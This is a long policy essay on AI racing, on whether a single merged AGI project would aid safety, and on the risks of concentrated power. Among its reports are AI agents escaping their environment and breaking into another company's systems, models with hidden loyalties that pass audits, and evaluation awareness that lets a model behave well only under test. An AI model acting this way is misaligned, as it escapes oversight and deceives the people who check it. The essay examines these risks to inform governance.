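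Some employees blame the race directly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's warning about the danger, though he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Insiders can see decisions that outsiders can't, but they don't know what their employer would have done without competitors.

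Developers can choose to be cautious on their own even when they face rivals. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model without waiting for other developers. But OpenAI acted only after an incident, and a pause like that comes too late if the first serious failure is irreversible.

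### Do rivals copy good practices?

Amodei gives the main testimony for a race to the top. He says that once a few recruits tell other companies which practice drew them to Anthropic, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He accepts that commercial competition also causes a "very real" race to the bottom, and that a safety-minded company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

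Amodei is well placed to know what recruits tell him, but he isn't a neutral witness, because a race to the top is Anthropic's main justification for competing at the frontier. He also doesn't name the practices that spread this way or the companies that adopted them, so nobody can check his account case by case. A stronger test is to look for practices with a known starting date and see when rivals adopted them.

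Safety frameworks are one such practice. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic takes credit for encouraging both. The order fits that claim, but the companies may also have been responding to governments, which were asking for the same thing. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind.

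The clearest case of a safety practice spreading between competitors is a pair of internal reports. In October 2024 Anthropic introduced Capability Reports, which gather the evidence on what a model can do, and Safeguards Reports, which assess its protections. Six months later, OpenAI adopted reports with the same names. A footnote in OpenAI's framework acknowledges that this "parallels" Anthropic's policy, and another credits Meta's framework with helping to shape the criteria for deciding which dangers to track. These footnotes are better evidence than timing alone, because they come from OpenAI itself, which had little reason to flatter a rival. They don't show whether OpenAI adopted the reports to appeal to recruits or customers, or simply because it found them useful.

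OpenAI adopted the reports in the same document that allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival was careless. Ten months later, Anthropic made its promises to delay depend on competitors. Weaker commitments can spread between companies too, although neither company has said that it copied the other.

The companies have copied each other's reports, tests and published frameworks, which are visible to recruits and regulators and cost little compared with training a model. They have abandoned pledges that would have required them to stop work while rivals continued. Similarly, Anthropic says it will try to match a competitor's better safeguard if the cost is similar or lower, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. There therefore seems to be a race to the top for cheap, visible precautions, but there is little sign of one for expensive delays.

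Practices that take little effort to adopt can still have large effects if they become law. According to GovAI, the voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI has since published a separate document explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. Once the law requires a practice, its spread is weak evidence about the effects of competition. But companies had already shown that the practices were workable, which probably made it easier for legislators to require them.

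### Airlines and emissions tests

Other industries have much longer records than AI, and they show that competition can affect safety in different ways. In 1978 the US Congress ended federal control over which routes airlines flew and what they charged. Competition increased sharply, and the accident rate continued its long decline, although many people had expected the airlines to cut spending on maintenance and training.

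This doesn't show that competition made flying safer, since better aircraft, navigation and training were reducing accidents before 1978 and kept doing so afterwards. Congress had also deregulated only the business side of the industry, and the Federal Aviation Administration went on certifying aircraft, licensing pilots and inspecting maintenance. Financial pressure also seemed to affect safety. In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose examined 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that lower profits went with higher accident rates, especially among smaller airlines.

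The results were much worse in vehicle-emissions testing. In many American states, private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more local competitors passed considerably more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Areas with many garages may differ from others in unmeasured ways, so the higher pass rates could have several causes. The loss of customers shows more directly how competition could produce leniency, since a driver who fails the test at one garage can more easily go to another when there are more nearby.

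Competition gave customers in both industries more of what they wanted, but this was good for safety only in the case of the airlines. Airline passengers want to arrive safely. They can't inspect an engine, but they hear about crashes, and official investigators publish the causes. A crash also kills the airline's own crew, destroys an expensive aircraft and damages the company's reputation. Drivers want their cars to pass the emissions test. They can see at once whether a garage is lenient, and the pollution from a faulty car falls mostly on other people.

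AI products have something in common with both. A business that buys an AI coding tool suffers if the tool deletes its files or leaks its data, so it has good reason to prefer a careful developer. Competition may well improve that kind of safety. But most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would not be the developer's customers. Many customers may even dislike the safeguards against such an attack, because filters that block dangerous requests sometimes block harmless ones too. In that respect AI developers are closer to the emissions testers, except that a catastrophe could also harm the developer, which gives it some reason for caution even if its customers don't care.

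Regulation also helps to explain the difference. Airlines competed under safety rules set by a public agency, which also inspected them. The emissions testers were themselves the inspectors, and the drivers whose cars they tested paid them. Some proposals would let AI companies choose and pay their own auditors, who may have a similar motive to be lenient because they would compete for clients.

### What experts expect

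*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025. The experts gave anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's answers and could then revise their own. For nearly all of the 24 risks, they judged AI users and the wider public to be highly or extremely vulnerable. They rated developers as less vulnerable, but gave developers and governments the main responsibility for reducing the risks. Saeri and colleagues note that aviation, medicine and nuclear power show the same split between those exposed to harm and those responsible for preventing it. Binding standards and liability help to protect those exposed in these industries, but comparable mechanisms for AI are new or absent.

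Competition was among the five most severe risks, with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, the same score as dangerous capabilities and as weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe from competition by 2030 at 16.6%. A catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

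These figures are opinions, so they can't establish whether competition causes carelessness. The survey's description of the risk already stated that racing makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems, so the experts were rating how bad that would be, not whether it was true. The risks also overlap, since a rushed model might cause harm through a cyberattack. When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, competition was not among the five most popular answers.

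Power concentration, which the survey grouped with an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, scored almost the same as competition. Its average severity was 3.47, and the experts gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. When Saeri and colleagues asked them to assume practical, cost-effective countermeasures, their estimate fell to 7% for competition but only to 11% for power concentration. One expert explained that the organisations developing AI are often best placed to capture its benefits, so their advantage reinforces itself and is hard to undo with technical measures alone.

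## What would a single project make possible for safety?

If rivalry makes AI developers careless, the most direct remedy is to remove the rivals. A government could merge its AI companies into one project, or let one of them continue and close the rest. Forethought's 2024 note on a single Western (in practice, American) project, by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives most of the reasons for doing this, though critics think it understated some of them.

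### No domestic rival to outrun

A single project could test a model for months without another American company overtaking it. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can only be as careful as its lead over the closest rival allows. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are one another's closest rivals, so merging them would widen the gap between the leader and the next developer.

Forethought gives several reasons why the benefit might be smaller than it looks. Teams within one project can still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. A merger would also end any race to the top, in which competitors have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. That loss looks smaller now than it did in 2024, because companies have since dropped their pledges to pause, though they still copy each other's less demanding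 precautions.

Critics of the note also argue that building fewer frontier systems would reduce the risk even if no developer rushed, because any new system might turn out to be dangerously misaligned. If each system carried an independent 5% risk of catastrophe, the total risk would be 5% for one system, 14% for three and 23% for five.

However, this risk depends on the number of systems rather than the number of companies. A single project that trained five models in succession would take the same five chances, unless it used the time between them to make the next one safer. The total risk would also be lower if the systems shared flaws, since they would tend to be safe or unsafe together. The argument also assumes that one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever the well-aligned ones do. People who expect well-aligned systems to restrain a misaligned one may welcome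 more attempts.

### Turning a lead into time for safety

Suppose a project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both normally progress at the same speed. If the leader stops all work on capability, the rival catches up after six months. If the leader continues at half speed, the rival gains half a month every month, so the lead lasts a year. In general, a lead of L months lasts L / (1 − f) months when the leader works at a fraction f of the rival's speed. Whether it stops or slows to half speed, the leader can move six months' worth of effort from capability to safety. Slowing to half speed spreads that effort over a year rather than six months, which helps when experiments take a long time to run.

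Suppose two American companies are both six months ahead of a Chinese developer. Neither can pause without letting the other take the lead. Merging them would remove that threat, but the merged company could still lose its lead to the Chinese developer if it paused for too long.

| What happens | Longest full pause before a rival draws level |
|---|---|
| The two companies stay separate and make no agreement | None |
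| They merge and nothing else changes | 6 months |
| They merge, and pooling their chips puts them another 6 months ahead | 12 months |
| They merge, and the Chinese developer responds by gaining 3 months | 3 months |
| They merge, and spies steal the latest weights | Little or none |
| They stay separate, and a regulator makes both pause together | 6 months |

A real lead might be shorter, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about three months behind in early December 2026. In Gan's race model, a common rule added more than four years to the dangerous period, far more time than a three-month lead could provide.

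Forethought thinks a pause would be most valuable between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, because that is when AI would first threaten humanity's survival and when safety work would be especially useful. A project that used up its lead earlier would have none left for that period.

### Pooling chips

A project could pause for longer if it first built a bigger lead. Forethought points out that speeding up American development could reduce racing later, since a project that was further ahead could slow down with less risk of being overtaken.

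Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that consolidating American computing resources would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. That alone would probably bring forward the growth in the size of training runs by about a year. They also calculated that a project spending the same share of the economy as the Apollo programme did at its peak, about $244 billion a year, could carry out a training run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's by the end of 2027.

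In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that total investment in AI chips and data centres was on course to reach nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026. Government funding on the scale of the Apollo programme would now be modest next to private spending, so the main thing a government could contribute is consolidation.

Based on Epoch AI's tentative estimates, merging OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 would have given a single project roughly two and a half times the computing power of the largest of the three. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million, and Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's 4 million, which brings the total to about 4.6 million. OpenAI's computing power had been growing fourfold a year, and growth at that rate would produce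 the same increase in about eight months. The gain from merging would come only once, and the project couldn't use all of it for training unless it stopped serving the companies' customers.

More chips don't automatically produce a bigger lead. Berg and Ho warn that very large training runs require preliminary experiments that take time. Forethought expects a merged project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less innovative. AI development depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which data to use and how to fix a failing training run. Competition lets the company that manages these best pull ahead, but a merged project has only one management, which may not be the best of those it replaced.

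Bureaucracy would slow capability work, which might seem good for safety, but it would also slow safety research and use up the project's lead. By the formula above, a project that worked at 80% of its rival's speed would lose a six-month lead in 30 months, even if it never deliberately paused.

### How China might respond

Forethought expects an American merger to prompt China to speed up, perhaps by centralising its own AI development. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. The American lead could therefore shrink even if the merged project worked faster than the separate companies had.

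If China is likely to centralise anyway, however, the case for an American merger becomes stronger. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected that China would keep about 12% of the world's AI computing power but combine it in one national project. By Epoch AI's estimate, about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide at the end of 2025. A 12% share would be 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI had but less than half the combined total of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A united China could match the largest American developer, but not a merged American project. This assumes that China would move the chips from all its other uses of AI to the national project.

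China may not be planning any such effort. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that it "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and they urge the United States not to provoke a race. They note that states have started preventive wars when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over AI research that seems harmless, but they think an attack would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

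The effect of a merger therefore depends partly on why China thinks it is happening. A project the US government announced as a way to beat China would be more provocative than one it created to make AI safer and combined with an offer of talks. But Chinese officials would have little reason to trust the American explanation, since the pooled chips could serve either purpose.

### One target for thieves

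A rival that steals the latest weights can eliminate a lead overnight. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that American frontier research is vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, and that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading laboratories. An older talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, placed most AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a security scale. Stopping determined attacks by the most capable states would require level 5, which could take five years of research and a huge investment.

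A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on each and closer ties to government agencies. Dividing development among several companies also gives thieves several chances. Suppose spies have a 20% chance of stealing the weights from each of three companies with equally advanced models. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. A single project would be safer as long as the chance of a theft from it was below 49%, even if it were a much more tempting target. The advantage of merging would be larger if one of the three companies had weaker security than the others.

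Forethought doubts that a single project would clearly be more secure. A national project might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, before its defences were ready. A very large project might also employ more people than the separate companies would have, giving spies more opportunities to recruit someone. The American government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves to the same standard.

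Critics replied that it is fairer to compare models of equal ability. A model is equally useful to a thief whoever built it, so a merger that improves security should reduce theft. This is a good objection to the claim that a merged project would be a more tempting target simply because it was more advanced. It doesn't fully answer the worry about China, because creating a national project would show how important the US government thought AGI was. China might then try harder to steal a model of any given ability.

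Forethought concludes that a merger would do more to protect weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has both the skill and the strongest motive to persist. The five-year estimate for reaching level 5 is also a problem however development is organised. A merger might shorten that time by concentrating money and expertise, but a project with a lead of several months could not wait for the work to finish without losing its lead.

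### One place to inspect

Inspectors who oversee several developers have to understand several sets of rules. For example, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that OpenAI's framework called for tests for dangerous capabilities each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic's each time it quadrupled and Google DeepMind's each time it grew sixfold. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods. A single project would have one testing schedule, and its inspectors could work permanently at its facilities.

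But the inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody else was training a frontier model. By Epoch AI's estimate, most AI chips would probably be outside the project even if it absorbed the five developers with the most computing power, and someone would have to monitor how the owners used those chips.

A merger would also leave fewer outside experts to check the inspectors' conclusions. Engineers at a rival company know what a frontier training run looks like and have a reason to expose a competitor's misconduct. With only one project, most people with that knowledge would work for the organisation under inspection.

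### Shared staff and findings

Companies may keep a safety method secret because it reveals how their models work or gives them a commercial advantage. The earlier example of four developers searching for an alignment method showed that such secrecy can make it very unlikely that all of them will be safe. In a single project, one team's discovery could reach the others without negotiation over trade secrets.

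A merged project could still pursue several safety methods at once. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends giving each method its own team, with the teams meeting regularly to compare results and able to combine if one approach looks especially promising. But a project under military secrecy might restrict what its teams could tell one another, which would recreate some of the barriers between companies.

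Rivals can share some safety work without merging. In September 2026 OpenAI revealed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, as Yildirim (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the three were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. But agreeing on standards is easier than giving a competitor a valuable training method, so the companies may not share the findings they most want to protect.

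### The ability to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should create a single project, but identifies one "key advantage". The project could adopt a single set of danger thresholds for pausing, without the risk that a less careful American company would benefit from the pause.

Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, a junior engineer who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment could have the run halted immediately:

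1. The engineer contacts a designated colleague, who stops the run. This person has no dealings with the model while on duty, so that it can't manipulate them.
2. Staff send a written justification to the compliance and risk teams within about an hour.
3. Longer pauses need approval from increasingly senior people.
4. If the concern remains, a board of technical experts decides whether to resume.

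Toyota uses a similar principle in its factories, where any production line worker can pull a cord to stop the line. The AI project would also have planned checkpoints, including before training begins and before staff start using the model in their own work. At each one, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that it is safe to continue. The board could approve the next stage only by a supermajority. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the checkpoints to lead to pauses, because researchers can't yet produce a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's.

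A private company could adopt the same procedures, but competition makes them harder to use. It is also uncertain whether a national project would use them. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that when tests are inconclusive, fear of foreign adversaries might lead the project to accept some risk of catastrophe. Forethought adds that a project created to beat China could find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a larger lead.

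The US government already shows signs of this attitude. In September 2026 Axios quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". If officials who shared this view ran the project, the merger would remove the companies' reason to hurry, but the government would still have its own.

### What a regulator could do without a merger

Many of these benefits come from having one authority over AI development, which is possible with more than one developer. The table separates what a strong regulator could achieve from what only a merger would add.

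| Benefit | What a regulator over several builders could do | What a single builder would add |
|---|---|---|
| Less domestic racing | Make every company slow down together | No rivals with a motive to evade the rule |
| Protection against theft | Set high standards and help companies meet them | Fewer systems to defend |
| Easier inspection | Impose one testing schedule and compare companies' results | Fewer sites and methods to learn |
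| Shared safety findings | Require companies to disclose specified findings | Access to everything the builders know |
| More computing power | Reserve some chips for safety research | All the chips available for one training run |
| Ability to stop | Order every company to stop | One chain of command |

Pooling chips for a single training run is the benefit that most clearly requires a merger, but it is also the least directly connected to safety, since it helps only if the project later uses the extra lead for safety work. For the other benefits, the difference between a merger and regulation is mostly how reliably a regulator could enforce its rules. Forethought thinks governments could feasibly control the worst effects of racing between companies, but concedes that good regulation is hard, especially in such a new field.

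A regulator strict enough to decide who may train which model would itself centralise control, so some critics consider the choice between regulation and a single project a false one. Officials could also abuse that power. But the companies would still have their own experts and equipment, so no single group would hold both that power and the only advanced AI.

### How strong is the case?

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would be harmful on balance because it could concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They think no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

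They say they could come to favour a merger if it turned out that only a single project could be secure enough, that regulation could not restrain racing, or that China could not keep up. Their view also rests on putting the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many others in the field put it. Someone who thought the chance was much higher could reasonably accept more risk of government abuse in return for a few extra months of safety work.

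Aschenbrenner was much more confident in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote, "No startup can handle superintelligence," and predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Forethought agrees that the government will probably want to be heavily involved, but points out that it could work with several companies through contracts and partnerships. *America's Superintelligence Project* makes the security argument more forcefully than Forethought does. If China already has access to every leading laboratory, the American lead may be largely an illusion until security improves. That would be a strong reason for the government to intervene quickly, but it would justify a merger only if the government couldn't secure the companies separately.

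Industry leaders have also discussed a single developer. In October 2026 Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips rivals need to train AI. Another would combine OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). Describing these proposals doesn't mean Altman endorses them, but they illustrate the limit of a national merger. Combining the three American companies would leave Chinese developers in the race. Destroying every rival's chips would remove those developers, but their government might treat it as an act of war.

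The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a political case for public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), he calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be allowed to control. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he says he wants the government to seize the companies, not rescue them. He also objects that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Public ownership would take AI away from its present owners but could bring it even closer to the security agencies that worry him.

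One of Forethought's reasons for optimism about separate companies has weakened since 2024, because the leading developers have retreated from promises to pause unilaterally. Efforts to set common rules instead have made some progress. The companies are planning a standards body, and The Information reported in October that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. If those efforts fail to restrain the companies, the case for a merger will be considerably stronger than it was when Hadshar and Davidson wrote their note.

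## What could go wrong if one body controlled advanced AI?

Hadshar and Davidson leaned against a merger mainly because of the power it would give whoever ran the merged project. The worry applies whether a government, a company or an international body is in charge, and even if its leaders start with good intentions. This worry depends on a claim about what has restrained rulers in the past.

### Ruling without cooperation

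Every ruler depends on other people's cooperation. A president who wants to ignore an election result needs soldiers to control the streets, officials to carry out orders and engineers to keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commandos declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

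Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, each with an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8^10, or about 11%. In practice, commanders base their decisions partly on what the others do, and a coup can succeed despite a few refusals, but plotters still have to approach many people who might expose them.

Advanced AI could gradually reduce the number of people who can block a leader by refusing to cooperate. Once AI systems draft orders and analyse surveillance, a leader needs fewer officials. Autonomous drones and robots reduce the need for soldiers. If AI eventually does most of the work in the economy, strikes would put less pressure on the government, and it would depend less on taxing wages.

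Copies of one AI model would probably all obey an order or all refuse it, depending on how their developer had trained them. Whoever controls the training could teach the model to reject unlawful orders, which might make it a stronger barrier to a coup than any human army. They could also train it to obey one person, in which case it would be no barrier.

### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, gives the most detailed account of this danger. Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson, the lead author, at length in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The paper describes three ways a very small group, or even one person, might seize power.

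| Route | How it would work | Safeguards the paper proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty | A head of state or commander replaces staff with AI systems that answer only to that leader | Rules for how governments use AI, and several independent suppliers for critical systems |
| Secret loyalty | Insiders at a developer train AI systems that pass security tests but later act for the insiders | Audits that look for hidden loyalties |
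| Exclusive access | A few officials or executives keep the best AI for planning, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to themselves | Sharing the same capabilities with several other parties |

Centralised control would make all three easier. A government with one supplier has no independent system to fall back on if that supplier's models are disloyal. AI systems also help to train their successors, so they could pass secret loyalties on to them. With several developers, a buyer could ask one company to examine another's model. A single project also has exclusive access to the most capable AI as soon as it takes the lead. The paper therefore advises governments not to centralise AI development unless they must to reduce other risks.

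Nobody has carried out a coup using advanced AI, so the argument depends on forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Current systems can't police a city. Replacing an army with AI would take years and would be hard to hide, which would give legislators and voters time to object. A coup that relied on exclusive access to advanced AI would need less visible preparation, since it would start with software the insiders already had.

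### A prize worth capturing

A single project would also attract people who want to take it over, because one appointment might be enough to give them control. To direct several independent companies, they would have to gain influence in each one.

Power may also change the people who already hold it. Most people behave well partly because they depend on colleagues, customers or voters who can withdraw their support. The head of a project that no longer depended on anyone could ignore criticism with few consequences, and would probably hear less of it.

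The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people who live at someone else's mercy are dominated, and therefore unfree, however well that person treats them. On this view, a project whose leaders remained kind and made everybody richer could still be objectionable if everybody else's position depended on those leaders' goodwill.

### Rulers and values that can't be replaced

Dictatorships have ended when dictators died, successors quarrelled, armies changed sides or foreign rivals grew stronger. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could let an institution keep the same goals for an extremely long time. Digital systems don't age, and their owners can store identical copies and use some to correct errors in others. The institution would still need enough power to defeat any opposition, so the danger is greatest when it has no serious rival.

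Even a small risk of capture matters if the capture could be permanent. If a project had a 2% chance of being captured each year, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be 64%. In an ordinary state, citizens or rivals might later remove the usurpers, but AI could make that impossible.

Even a well-meaning project might cause lock-in by training AI systems to enforce its founders' moral views and leaving no way to revise them. People in most past centuries accepted slavery, so a project founded then could have made it permanent. But keeping every question open also has drawbacks, since few people today would want future rulers to be free to bring slavery back. Choosing which protections to fix is difficult, and a single project would give that choice to a small number of people.

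### The same fault in every copy

Suppose any developer's alignment method has a 5% chance of leaving a serious fault that tests don't detect. If one project makes all the world's advanced AI, there is a 5% chance that all of it has the fault. With five developers whose faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one has a faulty system rises to 23%, but the chance that all five do is about 1 in 3 million. Centralising therefore makes it much more likely that every system is faulty, although it lowers the chance that any system is. Real developers' faults are partly related, as the overlap in their models' mistakes suggests, so the advantage of having five would be smaller, and it would also depend on whether the sound systems could contain a faulty one.

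A fault in a sole supplier's model could be hard to find. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two related models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports significant rates of "evaluation awareness", meaning signs that the model recognised it was being tested. This didn't always show in its visible reasoning. A model that behaved well only during tests could pass them all and then fail wherever it was used. Anthropic also considered the risk that a misaligned model, once released, might undermine research at other large AI developers or decisions within major governments. It judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, but a sole supplier's model would be present in all of these institutions at once.

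### Criticism that stays inside

Errors last longer when outsiders can't learn of them. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others working on the Manhattan Project signed a petition asking President Harry Truman not to use the atomic bomb unless Japan had refused publicly announced surrender terms. The army classified the petition, and Truman probably never saw it. Secrecy prevented an open debate about using the bomb, though such a debate might not have changed his decision.

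Anthropic's policy of silently giving worse answers to possible competitors, which Konwinski criticised, shows how much faster criticism can work when outsiders know what a developer is doing. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company disclosed the policy in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. But when users asked about dangerous biology or hacking, Anthropic openly redirected them to a less capable model.

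Anthropic has replaced the original wording of the restriction, which Willison (2026) preserved. The restriction covered work such as building systems for training large models and designing AI chips. Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models. The company wanted to avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms" and said it was concerned that other developers might build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

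The critics included AI safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic. Howard objected that the company was letting itself use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He argued that the frontier would therefore keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Within two days Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible. Requests that trigger it now go to a model from its weaker Opus series. Anthropic kept the restriction, though Willison thought it would have been much better to drop it.

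The original policy resembled a secret loyalty in that the model served its developer's aims at the user's expense without telling the user. The important difference is that Anthropic had disclosed the policy, so critics could read it and customers could switch to OpenAI or Google. A classified project without competitors would have faced neither public criticism nor the risk of losing customers. But competition also helped create the policy, because a developer without rivals would have had no one to hold back.

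### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a developer can refuse a government. The department began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026) reported that the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security.

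The government then went well beyond ending its contracts with Anthropic. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently. They also banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these measures and describes the government's written justification as "slim".

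Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Refused to suspend one designation while it heard the case |
| 27 August | District court in California | Set aside the other designation |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. | Upheld its designation by two votes to one |

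The California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, according to a November summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Defense Secretary Hegseth's job included weighing the risks of new technology, and that he had acted within the law and the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The Washington decision left Anthropic shut out of military contracts (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

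On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

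The Pentagon has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. Voters also elect the government but not Anthropic's executives, so a company veto over military policy would be another form of unaccountable power. These arguments support ending a contract with Anthropic more clearly than they support forbidding other companies to deal with it.

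### Did rival suppliers help?

The Pentagon had other suppliers. In July 2025 it had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On the night of 27 February, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said it prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If the terms work as he described, OpenAI kept some of Anthropic's limits, but the deal also made Anthropic easier to replace.

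Having more suppliers makes it harder to prevent an objectionable use of AI but easier to expose it. Suppose a government asks three suppliers for something objectionable, and each independently has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that all three refuse, and so block the request, is 12.5%, compared with 50% if there were one supplier. The chance that at least one refuses is 87.5%, and a refusal can start a public argument.

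Rivals weakened Anthropic's bargaining power when it refused, but they may have strengthened its refusal in other ways. As one company among several, Anthropic had other customers and could survive the loss of military work. Industry trade associations (2026) filed a brief in its support, presumably because their members thought they could be next. A sole private supplier would have had more bargaining power, but the government would also have had a much stronger reason to take it over. If the government ran the project itself, there would be no company to refuse, and resistance would depend on individual employees, who would find it harder to leave for a comparable job.

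### Taking the lead for safety's sake

Some people who worry about careless developers want a careful one to get far ahead. The writer Scott Alexander defended keeping this option open in a late-2026 post, *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is the advice that employees should resign, and tell the media and governments why, if they think their company is recklessly building something that could end the world.

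Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, criticised the alternative that Alexander calls Plan C. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain platform, and describes Alexander as one of his heroes. He summarises the plan in four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race to widen their lead over those that don't.
2. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, the leading companies pause together. There may be only one of them by then.
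3. They devote all their effort to making one AI system safe.
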